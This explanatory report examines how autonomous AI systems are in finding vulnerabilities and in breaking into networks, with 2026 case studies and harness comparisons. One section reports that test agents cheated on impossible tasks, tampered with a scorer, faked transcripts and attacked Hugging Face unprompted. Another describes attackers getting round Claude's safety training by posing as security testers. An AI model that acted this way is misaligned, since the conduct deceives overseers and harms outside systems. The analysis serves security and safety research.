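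Cisco was harsher, writing that frontier models make plausible claims about vulnerabilities that are wrong "at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless". This seems too strong as a generalization. With a 30% false positive rate, a reviewer reads about 1.4 reports for each real flaw. A year earlier, Heelan had to deal with about 50 for each. Cisco also automated part of the checking by instructing its systems to make claims in a form that could be checked and then to check them.

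None of this contradicts Anthropic's account. A model can work better with an expert and still sometimes succeed without one. The companies were also describing different stages of the work: Anthropic used "no human intervention" to describe searching for vulnerabilities and exploiting them, while Axios's sources were largely talking about validation and fitting the models into a company's work. Each company had a commercial interest in its account. Anthropic sells access to models, while Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and XBOW sell security products and benefit if customers believe a model alone isn't enough.

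Whether criminals need as much help is less clear. Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks told Axios that attackers would learn to use these models more easily because they already understand how attacks work. Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the Go programming language, disagrees to some extent in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*. He thinks that finding potential flaws has become easy for everybody and that attackers probably have as much trouble as defenders working out which are real. But an attacker with a system to practise on can at least test an exploit there, and doesn't need to convince a maintainer that it matters.

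### Does checking afterwards cancel autonomy?

Mayoral-Vilches's scale rules out the top level if a person has any opportunity to veto something, which implies that a person who screens the AI's findings is doing part of the work. The AI that flags every line of Album supports this view. Its output includes the caption flaw but doesn't distinguish it from the rest of the code, so whoever picks out the right line has made the discovery.

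Lbath and colleagues take the opposite position. They grade systems from A0 to A5 by how much of each task is left to a person. At A3, a person still prepares each target or helps when the agent gets stuck. At A4, the agent completes the task on a given target without human intervention, and at A5 it also chooses its own targets. Having a person check the results afterwards doesn't lower the grade, because that is how anyone finds out whether the results are correct. Album's maintainers would also check a report from the best human security researcher, and nobody would conclude that the researcher had needed their help to find the flaw.

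To exclude systems like the one that flags every line, Lbath and colleagues add a separate requirement: a grade counts only if most of the results hold up. They place Big Sleep among the first agents to reach A3, in 2024, and date the first A4 discoveries to the middle of 2025. (AI agents collected and scored most of the evidence for these grades, and two of the authors reviewed each one.)

Human researchers are a good comparison, but the comparison doesn't make every kind of checking irrelevant to autonomy. A competent researcher has many wrong ideas about Album and discards most of them before writing to the maintainers. If an AI's operators discard its wrong ideas for it, the AI has done less of the job than the researcher. Checks by the maintainers therefore shouldn't affect how autonomous a discovery was, but sifting by the operators should count as part of the work people did. The size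 of that part depends on how many of the AI's reports were right before anyone sifted them.

Lbath and colleagues say XBOW reached A4 in about June 2025. By then, companies on HackerOne had judged 72% of its 886 closed reports to be genuine. XBOW's staff had reviewed the reports first, so the 72% reflects the work of both the software and the staff, and the software's own rate may have been lower.

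The figures for Mythos Preview are better evidence of what the AI could do. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, assessed 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as high or critical in severity and found that 90.6% were real. At this rate, a reviewer reads about 1.1 reports for each real flaw. The model had presumably filtered these findings itself, as it did in the earlier tests, which counts in its favour. Without the reviewers, maintainers would have received nearly the same flaws with some false alarms among them, whereas without Heelan's review they would have received about 50 false alarms for each real flaw and might well have stopped reading.

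So an AI's work can still count as autonomous when a person sifts its reports afterwards, as long as most of the reports are right. When nearly all of them are wrong, as in Heelan's longer runs, it is fairer to say that the person and the AI found the flaw together.

### Have machines taken over the checking?

By autumn 2026, machines could do much of the work of checking whether a reported vulnerability is real. In Microsoft's MDASH, some agents look for flaws, others debate whether each one is real and exploitable, and a final stage builds an attack to prove it, according to GeekWire. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), which covers operating system kernels, firmware, Windows drivers and web applications, found that giving agents a well-defined task and making them test their findings on running software significantly reduced false reports. Models that anyone can download also do this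 well. Lbath and colleagues cite an October 2026 test in which one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was run in a published harness and 94.5% of the resulting reports were true. They conclude that agents can now validate vulnerabilities without human intervention about as reliably as experts.

Checking suspected vulnerabilities takes a lot of effort for agents as well as for people. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) tested a defence called RedHerring, which adds harmless decoys to a program. The decoys look like vulnerabilities and take an agent a lot of effort to rule out. Agents with the same budget found 38.7% to 60.4% fewer real vulnerabilities when the decoys were present, mainly because they wasted effort checking the decoys.

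Some organisations still have a person check every report. In November 2026 Stöckli told Zorz that a GitHub researcher validates each one before the team sends it. The researchers also answer maintainers' questions and help test fixes, which Stöckli believes contributes to the team's 95% fix rate.

Anthropic has moved some way in the other direction by sending findings that no person has reviewed to maintainers who ask for them. It had sent 1,129 of these by May 2026. By November the total was 3,216, compared with 1,871 reports that an outside firm had reviewed, according to figures collected by Lbath and colleagues. Maintainers had fixed 25% of the reviewed reports and 5% of the unreviewed ones. This gap doesn't measure the effect of human review, because Anthropic sent the most severe findings for review and maintainers have more reason to fix those quickly.

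When nobody reviews a report before it goes out, the maintainers have to check it themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, described the effect in an October 2026 talk. His slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe recent AI reports as high in quality and technically correct, but "often wrong about security". Each one takes hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer. Internet Security Research Group's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) similarly found that an AI report probably identifies a real bug, but that mistakes about severity or exploitability are still common.

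In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. But in the larger review a month later, only 62.4% of the findings that the model had rated high or critical were both real and that serious. AI has therefore progressed further at confirming that a bug exists than at judging how serious it is.

This is probably because the answer often isn't in the code. Stöckli's example is a function that runs any command it receives, which may be what the program's makers intended. It is an exploitable vulnerability only if they didn't intend it and untrusted data can reach it. Album's caption flaw is serious if any visitor can add a caption. If only the website's owner can, most owners could do no worse with it than crash their own site. An agent that has read every line of Album may still not know how people set it up.

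## How much of the work people do when AI breaks into a network

An intruder who gets into a server knows that the method worked, so a break-in usually needs less checking afterwards than a suspected flaw does. People can still do much of the work, such as choosing the victim, building the harness and obtaining passwords beforehand, and deciding during the attack whether to go further. Outsiders rarely see this work, because spies and criminals don't publish accounts like Heelan's, which described the prompts given to o3 and counted its false reports. Somebody else has to reconstruct what they did.

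### An estimate from the AI company's logs

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a group that it believes the Chinese state sponsors. In September 2025 the company detected the group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to spy on technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Anthropic believed this was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

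People began each campaign by entering a target. They had built a harness that split the attack into small technical jobs, and they got round Claude's safety training by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for vulnerabilities, and wrote and tested exploits. A person had to approve the move from looking to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to reach other machines, and the final choice of which data to take. Anthropic's full report doesn't give the number of these decisions, but its shorter summary for general readers puts it at perhaps four to six per campaign.

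Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical work" and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the "total effort". The two figures may measure different things, since building the harness takes effort but few people would call it tactical work. Anthropic gives no formula, but two worked examples allow a rough check. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours taking data from a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. If short human times go with short Claude times, and long with long, people account for only 3 to 5 percent of the combined time. Pairing the longest human time with the shortest Claude time raises their share to one seventh. Claude's share in the examples is therefore probably higher than Anthropic's overall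 estimate, which may also cover work that the examples leave out.

Some of that work may have been checking Claude's results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. The group had to validate every result carefully, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. So Anthropic never claimed that this attack was fully autonomous, although some readers thought it had.

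Anthropic could see what the group asked Claude to do, which is better evidence than a victim would have, but it based the estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. At the peak there were thousands of requests, several per second, and Anthropic argues that this proves the use of an autonomous model. That rate does show that nobody was typing each request, but not how much judgement Claude was exercising, because an ordinary network scanner sends requests far faster, and the group's harness ran standard scanners and password crackers. Anthropic also saw only the activity that passed through Claude, so it couldn't measure the time people spent researching victims, writing the harness, or using the access they apparently handed on to other teams.

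As security researchers complained, Anthropic published no indicators of compromise (internet addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that defenders can look for in their own networks). It didn't name the victims either. These omissions make it hard for others to confirm the attacks or connect the group to earlier ones. They matter less for checking the AI's 80 to 90 percent share of the work, because an internet address looks the same whether a person or a model decided to use it. Outsiders would need the logs to check that share.

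### Inferring autonomy from traces

Sysdig made a stronger claim about the ransomware attack it investigated in 2026. The company's original account, *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), describes "a complete extortion operation driven end-to-end" by a language model. JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the attacker. The agent got into a server through the known Langflow vulnerability, searched it for passwords, looked for neighbouring machines, and arranged to keep its access. It then attacked the real target, a separate database server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration items, left a ransom note and deleted whole databases. It displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the victim couldn't have recovered the configurations even by paying.

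Sysdig couldn't see the agent's prompt or configuration. Clark inferred that a model was driving the attack from four kinds of trace.

The attacker's code was full of comments explaining the purpose of each step. People rarely write such comments in commands they will use only once, but language models do by default, so the comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code. A person could still have asked a chatbot for each piece and pasted it in.

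The speed of the corrections makes it unlikely that a person wrote them. When a login failed, the agent tested two possible causes 12 seconds later, and 19 seconds after that it sent 15 lines of new code that fixed the problem. A person could hardly read the error, work out the cause and write the correction in 31 seconds. A fixed script could be that fast, but the corrections throughout the attack suited the particular failure, so the script's author would have had to foresee a great many failures.

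Thirty-one seconds is too short for a person to have written the fix, but long enough for someone to have clicked "yes" to approve it. With more than 600 separate pieces of code sent in a short period, anyone approving them all can't have thought about each for long. The traces are therefore better evidence that the model made the judgements during the run than that nobody was in the loop.

Clark's third piece of evidence is that the agent read text planted on the target and did something that makes sense only if it understood the text. This suggests the agent was not a simple scanner. The agent did this in sessions weeks apart, so a person or a timer must have started it more than once.

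The fourth is ambiguous, as Clark acknowledges. The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's developer documentation. The model may have copied it from its training data. If so, any ransom would have gone to a stranger, and presumably nobody had checked the note. But the address belongs to a working wallet with 737 transactions, so the attacker may have supplied it.

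These traces are weak evidence of what happened before the attack. An agent told to "log in to this server with this password, encrypt the configuration and demand a ransom" would leave much the same traces as one told to "make some money". According to CyberScoop, Sysdig later accepted that a person had set up the operation and chosen the victim. The agent logged in to the database server with an administrator's credentials, but Sysdig never saw it collect them, and Clark calls their origin unknown. A person may have supplied them, or the agent may have found them in a session that Sysdig didn't record. If a person supplied them, the AI didn't work out how to get into the most important server, and "end-to-end" is too strong a description of what it did.

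An analysis by the security company Brandefense (2026) points out that the whole case depends on one vendor's research team. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) puts the word "first" in quotation marks. Sysdig sells products that detect attacks, so it benefits when such attacks seem new. But unlike Anthropic, it published indicators that other companies can search for and much of the attacker's code, so others can judge at least some of its reasoning.

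### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, as well as the messages the agents sent each other.

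The attack grew out of a test called ExploitGym, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In the test, an agent gets a program with a vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. On 8 July OpenAI began a series of runs with tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. Some of their tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the vulnerability they had to use couldn't be exploited.

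Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They noticed one another's activity in a shared system for installing software, and one of them turned part of that system into a message board. Roughly 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, and they could have passed by submitting them. But they wrongly believed the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to fool or tamper with the scorer. One of these projects led to Hugging Face.

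By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents were taking part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents organised much of this themselves. While it was active, one agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and 9 of the 30 agents that investigators sampled at random had at some point received work traceable to it. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it lay outside their task. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions from its logs.

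No person chose Hugging Face, approved the attack or wanted it to happen. These agents chose their target more independently than those in any other case here. But people had asked them to exploit software and given them the goal of passing the test. An agent asked to tidy a spreadsheet would have had less reason to break into anything. The number of agents also matters. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, then at most 3.5% joined the attack, so a test with a few dozen agents might never have produced it. The case is strong evidence that agents can choose a victim and attack it without instructions, but weaker evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary work.

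The investigators had access to the agents' reasoning, so they could say much more about motives than Clark could, but the records weren't completely reliable. The agents had found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained such substitutions, all on a small scale. There was too much material to read by hand, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. These problems could affect the exact counts, but they are unlikely to have hidden a person who ordered the attack.

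### Automated scanning and manual break-ins

In the campaign that Unit 42 described in July 2026, an AI agent started attacks by itself, but people working by hand caused all the confirmed damage. A headline could accurately have said that an AI launched attacks on its own, even though none of its attacks was confirmed to have succeeded. The agent may have done harm that nobody traced to it, but the case shows why it is necessary to distinguish launching an attack from breaking in.

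Attackers seem to be using several other agents for only part of the work. In *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, Riley (2026) reports that one attacker used CAIRN, a free harness that coordinates several agents, during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Another used a customised platform built on PentAGI, a similar tool, to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia for vulnerabilities between late August and early October. Riley says such tools automate "discrete steps" of live intrusions. Someone who uses an agent only to search for weak servers may save days of work but still make every important decision.

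### From a patch to a break-in

An attack by a system that Google announced in November 2026 and calls exploit_agent is the strongest candidate for an intrusion with no human involvement at any stage. Google's analysts believe it was the first cyberattack that AI ran from end to end, Otto reports.

The system connects several agents and language models. It continuously compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, infers what was wrong, drafts an exploit and runs it. If Album were on its list, the June patch would show it a new check on the length of captions, from which it could infer that long captions had been the problem. Album's maintainers would have helped it a good deal by showing it where to look. It could then attack sites whose owners hadn't yet updated. According to Riley, Google thinks attackers may find this more efficient than searching for zero-days.

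People built exploit_agent, connected it to the models and set up the server where Google found it. Its configuration file has a comment in Russian instructing whoever sets it up to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat". People probably also influenced the choice of victims, since the stolen data pointed to an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. All of this happened before the run, so it doesn't count as having a human in the loop.

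Unlike Sysdig, Google found the attack system itself, along with data from victims, on a server that the attackers had left exposed. A system's code can show whether it waits for approval, which the traces on a victim's machine usually can't. The stolen data suggests that the system did break in somewhere, but it doesn't show how often, and Matthews notes that Google didn't disclose how many organisations the attackers had breached. A system could run without a person whether it succeeds half the time or once in 10,000 attempts, and most of the supposed exploits that appeared after October's PHP patches didn't work.

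It is also unclear how much of the attack "end-to-end" covers. Otto quotes Google as saying that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time", which covers the attack only up to getting in. The server also held scripts for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords and keeping access, but Otto doesn't say whether agents or people ran them. In the JADEPUFFER case, Clark describes in detail what the agent did after it got in, but can't explain how it obtained the password for its main target.

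### What a percentage measures

Anthropic is the only one of these organisations to have given a percentage for the AI's share of the work, and that percentage could mean several things. Suppose a criminal group uses an agent to steal customer data from a company that runs Album. A person performs five of the operation's 1,000 actions: naming the company, supplying a stolen password, approving the break-in, approving the use of other passwords found inside, and choosing which data to copy. The AI performs the other 995, so its share by action count is 99.5%.

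Measuring in hours requires more assumptions. Suppose 900 of the AI's actions are probes to see which machines respond. A skilled person with an ordinary scanner could do them all in half an hour. The other 95 need some thought and would take the same person six minutes each, or 9.5 hours in total. The AI's work would therefore have taken a person 10 hours. The five human actions took two hours, mostly spent picking the company. By this measure, the AI's share is 10 of the 12 hours, or 83%.

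The group also spent 38 hours building the harness. If those hours count, people did 40 hours of work and the AI's share drops to 20%. If the group uses the same harness against 20 companies, each attack accounts for 1.9 of those hours, and the AI's share rises to 72%.

| Measure | AI | People | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 995 | 5 | 99.5% |
| Hours each actually spent, if the AI ran for four | 4 | 2 | 67% |
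| Hours a skilled person would have needed | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| The same, including building the harness | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| The same, with the harness shared among 20 attacks | 10 | 3.9 | 72% |

If we compare the hours that people and the AI spent, a faster AI gets a smaller share of the work. If the group switched to a model that worked twice as fast, the AI would spend two hours instead of four while people still spent two, so its share would fall from 67% to 50% even though it had done the same things.

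The person's five actions made up 0.5% of the total, but the person was needed at every stage. If nobody names a company, the agent has nothing to attack. Without the stolen password, it may never get in. If nobody approves the break-in, the group ends up with only a list of machines. If nobody approves the use of the other passwords, the agent stays on the first server, and if nobody chooses the data, it copies nothing. Removing one of the 900 probes would probably make no difference.

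Some of the AI's actions, such as running the exploit that worked, were just as necessary as the person's. When several steps are all necessary, the result can't sensibly be divided among them into shares that add up to 100%. The two approvals are necessary only because the harness waits for them, and a script that always answered "yes" could replace both if the person would never have refused. A list of companies could replace the first choice if the group didn't much care whom it robbed, and an instruction to copy everything could replace the last. No script could produce the stolen password, though the agent might find another way in.

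The measures give different results because each captures something different. Counting actions roughly shows how much activity a defender will have to deal with, but the result depends on how the log divides that activity into actions. If the scan of 900 machines counts as one action, the AI's share falls from 99.5% to 95%. Counting hours shows how much labour the group saves, and so how many more attacks the same people could carry out. Removing people's actions shows whether an attack could go ahead without them.

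Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 percent is probably closest to a measure of labour. It can't be a count of actions, because four to six human decisions among thousands of requests would put the AI's share above 99 percent. If people did only 10 to 20 percent of the work of each campaign, the same people could run five to ten times as many campaigns as without AI, provided nothing else limited them. That would be a serious change even if every campaign still paused for a person's approval.

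The other cases show that we can learn little about what caused an attack or its damage by counting actions. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents carried out all the reconstructed actions, but the attack would not have happened if OpenAI hadn't run the test. In Unit 42's case, an agent that scanned thousands of systems could have performed nearly all the actions without causing any of the confirmed damage.

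### What Google had ruled out by September

On 8 September 2026, Google published the previous edition of its quarterly report on attackers' use of AI. According to SiliconANGLE, Google wrote that it had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines "deployed against targets in the wild". The other four cases in this section were already public by then, so if Google was right, the earlier claims of autonomy might seem wrong.

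That doesn't follow from Google's statement alone, because Google was describing what it had observed. According to CyberInsider, Google's report drew on break-ins its Mandiant unit had investigated, its tracking of attackers, and activity on its platforms. GTG-1002 used Anthropic's model, and Sysdig discovered JADEPUFFER, so both attacks could have been fully autonomous without appearing in Google's data.

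Google had seen attacks in which AI did much of the work. Morris describes one in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. An attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used an AI coding chatbot and instructions for agents to build and run a campaign that collected large numbers of passwords in less than six hours. CyberInsider adds that the attacker had prepared the agents' instructions in advance. Google evidently didn't consider an attack fully autonomous just because it was fast and highly automated.

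This standard conflicts with the earlier cases less than it seems to. Anthropic said GTG-1002's attack ran largely, not fully, without human intervention, and Unit 42 reported manual exploitation. Nobody had deployed OpenAI's agents against Hugging Face, so Google could leave that attack out of a report on attackers' misuse of AI. But eSecurity Planet's paraphrase is broader and covers any end-to-end attack in the wild. The Hugging Face attack is much harder to exclude under that wording, because the agents attacked a real company's systems and no person directed them.

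JADEPUFFER is the difficult case. Google might have excluded it because a person chose the victim and set up the operation. But people also set up exploit_agent and seem to have steered it towards French websites, so the same rule would exclude exploit_agent and contradict Google's November announcement. A more consistent reason would be that a fully autonomous "pipeline" has to work out how to exploit a vulnerability as well as carry out the attack. JADEPUFFER got in through a flaw that attackers already knew how to use, and reached its main target with a password of unknown origin. exploit_agent developed its own exploits from patches. Sysdig could then be right that an AI ran a ransomware attack once it was inside, and Google could still be right that exploit_agent was the first to automate getting in.

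Mitchell's version of the September statement is narrower and covers only zero-days. It would not contradict Sysdig's claim, because JADEPUFFER relied on old vulnerabilities. It would conflict with the attack by OpenAI's agents, which exploited zero-days, unless Google was counting only criminals and spies. It also doesn't fit well with Riley's account, in which the November report reverses the September statement. That reversal makes sense only if Google had meant known vulnerabilities as well.

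## Whether the model or the software around it made the discovery

When Heelan used o3 to find a flaw in the Linux kernel, he had no harness and, as Irregular points out, used only OpenAI's ordinary programming interface. Many of the systems that companies have announced since then put a model inside a harness that controls which code it reads, how many times it tries and which of its reports are kept, but the companies still tend to credit the model in their announcements.

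The answer matters for security as well as for credit. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it considered the model's hacking ability dangerous. If a cheap model in a good harness could find the same flaws, limiting access to Mythos Preview protected less software than it seemed to.

### What a harness does

Suppose that Album consists of 2,000 files. A harness that searches it for flaws usually goes through some version of these steps:

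1. It ranks the files, so that the model starts where flaws are likely. Anthropic had Mythos Preview rate the files itself. DeepSec, the open-source harness that Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) used in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, picks out suspicious files with simple text patterns.
2. It splits the code into pieces that the model can study closely, such as single files. It may add notes on the rest of the program, because Album might receive a caption in one file and store it in another.
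3. It runs many copies of the model in parallel, sometimes several on the same piece, since a model can miss a flaw in one run and find it in the next.
4. It tests the candidates. It may send a test copy of Album a very long caption, or ask another copy of the model to look for reasons why the report is wrong.
5. It removes duplicates. When the company Echo ran three models on three open-source projects, they produced 446 findings. Only 121 remained after Echo removed repeats, false alarms and problems that no attacker could reach, according to Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*.

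Harnesses differ in how much their authors assume about the target. One written only for Album might start a test copy, log in, add a photograph and try captions of many lengths. Its author would have already guessed that captions were worth testing, and would deserve much of the credit for finding the caption flaw. A general security harness, such as DeepSec or Microsoft's MDASH, includes advice on how vulnerabilities usually arise but nothing about captions. A plain coding tool for ordinary programming, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, lets a model read files and run commands.

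Swapping one plain coding tool for another seems to matter fairly little. *VEX-Bench* (2026) tested models on 75 cases of judging whether a known vulnerability in a borrowed component affected a project. GPT-5.5 did better in Codex than in a similar tool called OpenCode, but it used more than twice as many tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. This task is easier than finding a new vulnerability, though. In *Will It Mythos?* (2026), the blogger swelljoe tried several models on flaws that Mythos Preview had found, using both full coding tools and a very simple harness. No model did better in a full coding tool than in the simple harness, and a couple did worse.

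### The dispute over Mythos Preview's finds

Within two days of Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026, Stanislav Fort tested whether other models could detect two of the flaws it described. Fort founded AISLE, a company whose system finds and fixes vulnerabilities using widely available models, so AISLE benefits if customers conclude they don't need Mythos Preview.

The flaw in FreeBSD resembles Album's caption flaw. The code copies data from the network into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it fits. The flaw in OpenBSD is subtler because it appears only when certain numbers are so far apart that the program's comparisons produce contradictory results.

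In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes cutting out the faulty FreeBSD function, adding a note on where its input came from, and sending it to each of eight models in a single request without tools. All eight found the flaw, including a small model that costs $0.11 per million tokens. The prompt for the OpenBSD flaw hinted at the problem, but only one of eight models, GPT-OSS-120b, worked it out fully. Another worked out part of it, and Qwen3 32B declared the code secure. Fort concludes that a company's lasting advantage in this field comes from the system around the model.

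A reader, Chase Brower, then gave one of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated this test with seven models. They reported the flaw in all 20 runs on the faulty code, but they still reported a flaw in 13 of 19 runs on the repaired code. A program that always printed "vulnerable" would also have scored 20 out of 20 on the faulty code, so the earlier eight-out-of-eight result is weak evidence that the models understood the flaw. Fort published these failures and argued that they show why a harness has to filter what the model reports. That is reasonable, but it makes the original experiment less impressive.

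Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran a harder test the same month, described in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the whole file that contained each flaw, eight times each, with a simple request to find the vulnerability. It then repeated the test with only the faulty function. The table shows how many of the eight runs mostly identified the flaw. For FreeBSD, a run counted if the model's main finding was the right function and it explained part of how the flaw works. For OpenBSD, the main finding had to include at least two of the three conditions that cause the flaw.

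| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 6 or 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 6 or 7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 or 8 |

(Semgrep's summary tables and its run-by-run tables differ by one in four places.)

By this standard, the models succeeded in 3 of 80 runs with whole files and in more than 50 of 80 with single functions. Semgrep's summary, that no model found either flaw without "extremely revealing hints", understates the models' results on FreeBSD. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained part of the mechanism in all 16 of their runs on the single function, and Semgrep withheld full marks because they left out one detail.

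In another 18 of the whole-file runs, the model mentioned the right function but put a different bug first. A harness that tested every candidate might have found the flaw in some of these runs. Eight runs are also few compared with the thousand Anthropic ran with its agent on OpenBSD. A model that finds a flaw in 1% of its runs has a 92% chance of missing it eight times in a row.

Semgrep recommends using fixed rules to pick out interesting code before a model reads it, which is close to what its products do. The experiment doesn't test that advice directly, because Anthropic had already published where the faulty functions were, so Semgrep didn't need rules to pick them out.

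### Recognising a flaw and finding it

A model that can recognise a flaw may still be unable to find it, because most code is sound. Suppose Album has 10,000 functions, one of them faulty, and a model always recognises the faulty one but also wrongly reports 5% of the others. Somebody who gives it only the faulty function gets one correct report, but running it over the whole program adds about 500 false ones. For one report in ten to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

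Choosing which code to show the model is also part of the search. Fort and Semgrep could select the right code because they already knew where the flaws were. Heelan did too when testing whether o3 could detect a flaw that Heelan had already found by hand.

Swelljoe's test shows the gap on a slightly larger scale. It used nine flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and Claude Opus had confirmed that it could understand each one when pointed straight at it. The models were given the right file but no hint about what to look for, and GPT-5.5 found four of the nine. Searching the whole program would have been harder. Swelljoe ran each model only once per flaw and warns that the test proves nothing.

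If a model can recognize a flaw when shown the right code, a harness can use it to search for flaws by showing it every piece of the code in turn, as long as something then removes the false reports. Fort tried this next with nano-analyzer, a scanner of about 1,700 lines described in *System Over Model*, which doesn't try to guess where flaws are. For each file, a model writes a short briefing on what the code does and where outside data enters. In a second request, the model uses that briefing to look for flaws. In further requests, it questions each finding and can search the rest of the program for evidence. The model never runs any code. The scanner's default model, GPT-5.4 nano, was the smallest that OpenAI offered. A surprising amount of the scanner's code is there to read the model's answers, because the model couldn't reliably put them in the format that Fort asked for.

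Fort first ran six models in this harness on the whole FreeBSD file. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired file only once in 18. GPT-OSS-20b gives the clearest view of what the harness added. Without it, the model had raised a false alarm on the repaired function in all three runs. Inside nano-analyzer, it raised none in three runs on the repaired file, though it also missed the real flaw once. (Fort also changed how much code the model saw, so the harness may not explain the whole difference.)

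Fort then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, in ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the model's own checks. Fort used coding assistants to review the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores more closely, and several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug in the same part of the kernel as the flaw found with Mythos Preview, and the project's security team began investigating another that appeared to be 26 years old. All of this, including a scan of OpenBSD and the earlier tests, cost less than $100.

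This is much better evidence for Fort's view than the isolated functions were, because nobody knew where the new bugs were. But it doesn't show that a small model found them alone. Coding assistants and people did the final sorting, and the assistants probably ran on stronger models. Fort also expected the scanner to miss most of the 15 vulnerabilities that AISLE's full system had found in the encryption software OpenSSL, and didn't report that the scanner found the subtle OpenBSD flaw.

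An independent researcher who writes as clearbluejar then ran Fort's scanner with two models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. Clearbluejar teaches a paid course on this method and liked Fort's argument from the start. *System Over Model, Tested* reports a scan of about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the flaw Mythos Preview had found. With Gemma 4 31B, the scanner produced 157 candidates and kept 30 as valid. Clearbluejar read all 30 and found one real defect, unrelated to that flaw. Gemma had processed the faulty function, but its output described a length check that wasn't there. The other model, GPT-OSS-20b, did report the flaw, but it rated the report valid in only one of three rounds of checking, so the scanner dropped it.

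Both misses were partly bad luck. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further runs on that file, and GPT-OSS-20b kept the finding in 11 of 14 further attempts to check it. Anyone who stopped after the first run would have wrongly concluded that Gemma couldn't find the flaw.

The false reports were a more lasting problem. Clearbluejar added a stage in which the same model traces each finding back to a place where an attacker could supply data. This stage cut Gemma's 30 findings to 5 and the other model's 21 to 4. When clearbluejar put the real flaw through it separately, Gemma kept the flaw in all five runs. The harness made the list short enough to read, but a person still had to check it. The idea of asking whether an attacker could reach the code also came from a person.

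### A two-by-two comparison

None of these experiments measures how much of Mythos Preview's success came from the model, because none of them included Mythos Preview. Separating the two contributions requires at least four tests: a weak and a strong model, each in a minimal and an elaborate harness, searching the same code with the same budget. Here are some invented results for Album, counted in vulnerabilities found:

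| | Minimal harness | Elaborate harness |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 2 | 6 |
| Strong model | 8 | 30 |

The strong model in the elaborate harness finds 28 more vulnerabilities than the weak model in the minimal one. If the company upgrades the model first, that upgrade adds 6 and the harness upgrade then adds 22. If it upgrades the harness first, that upgrade adds 4 and the model upgrade then adds 24. The model upgrade therefore accounts for either 21% or 86% of the same improvement, depending on the order.

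If the bottom right cell were 12 instead of 30, the model would add 6 and the harness 4 in either order, and it would be fair to split the credit 60 to 40. Credit has such a clear split only when the value of each part doesn't depend on the other. When it does, we can share out the credit by averaging over the two orders, which gives the model 15 and the harness 13, but these averages don't measure what the company would lose by giving up either one. Without the strong model it would lose 24 of its 30 finds, and without the elaborate harness 22. These losses add up to more than 30 because many of the finds need both.

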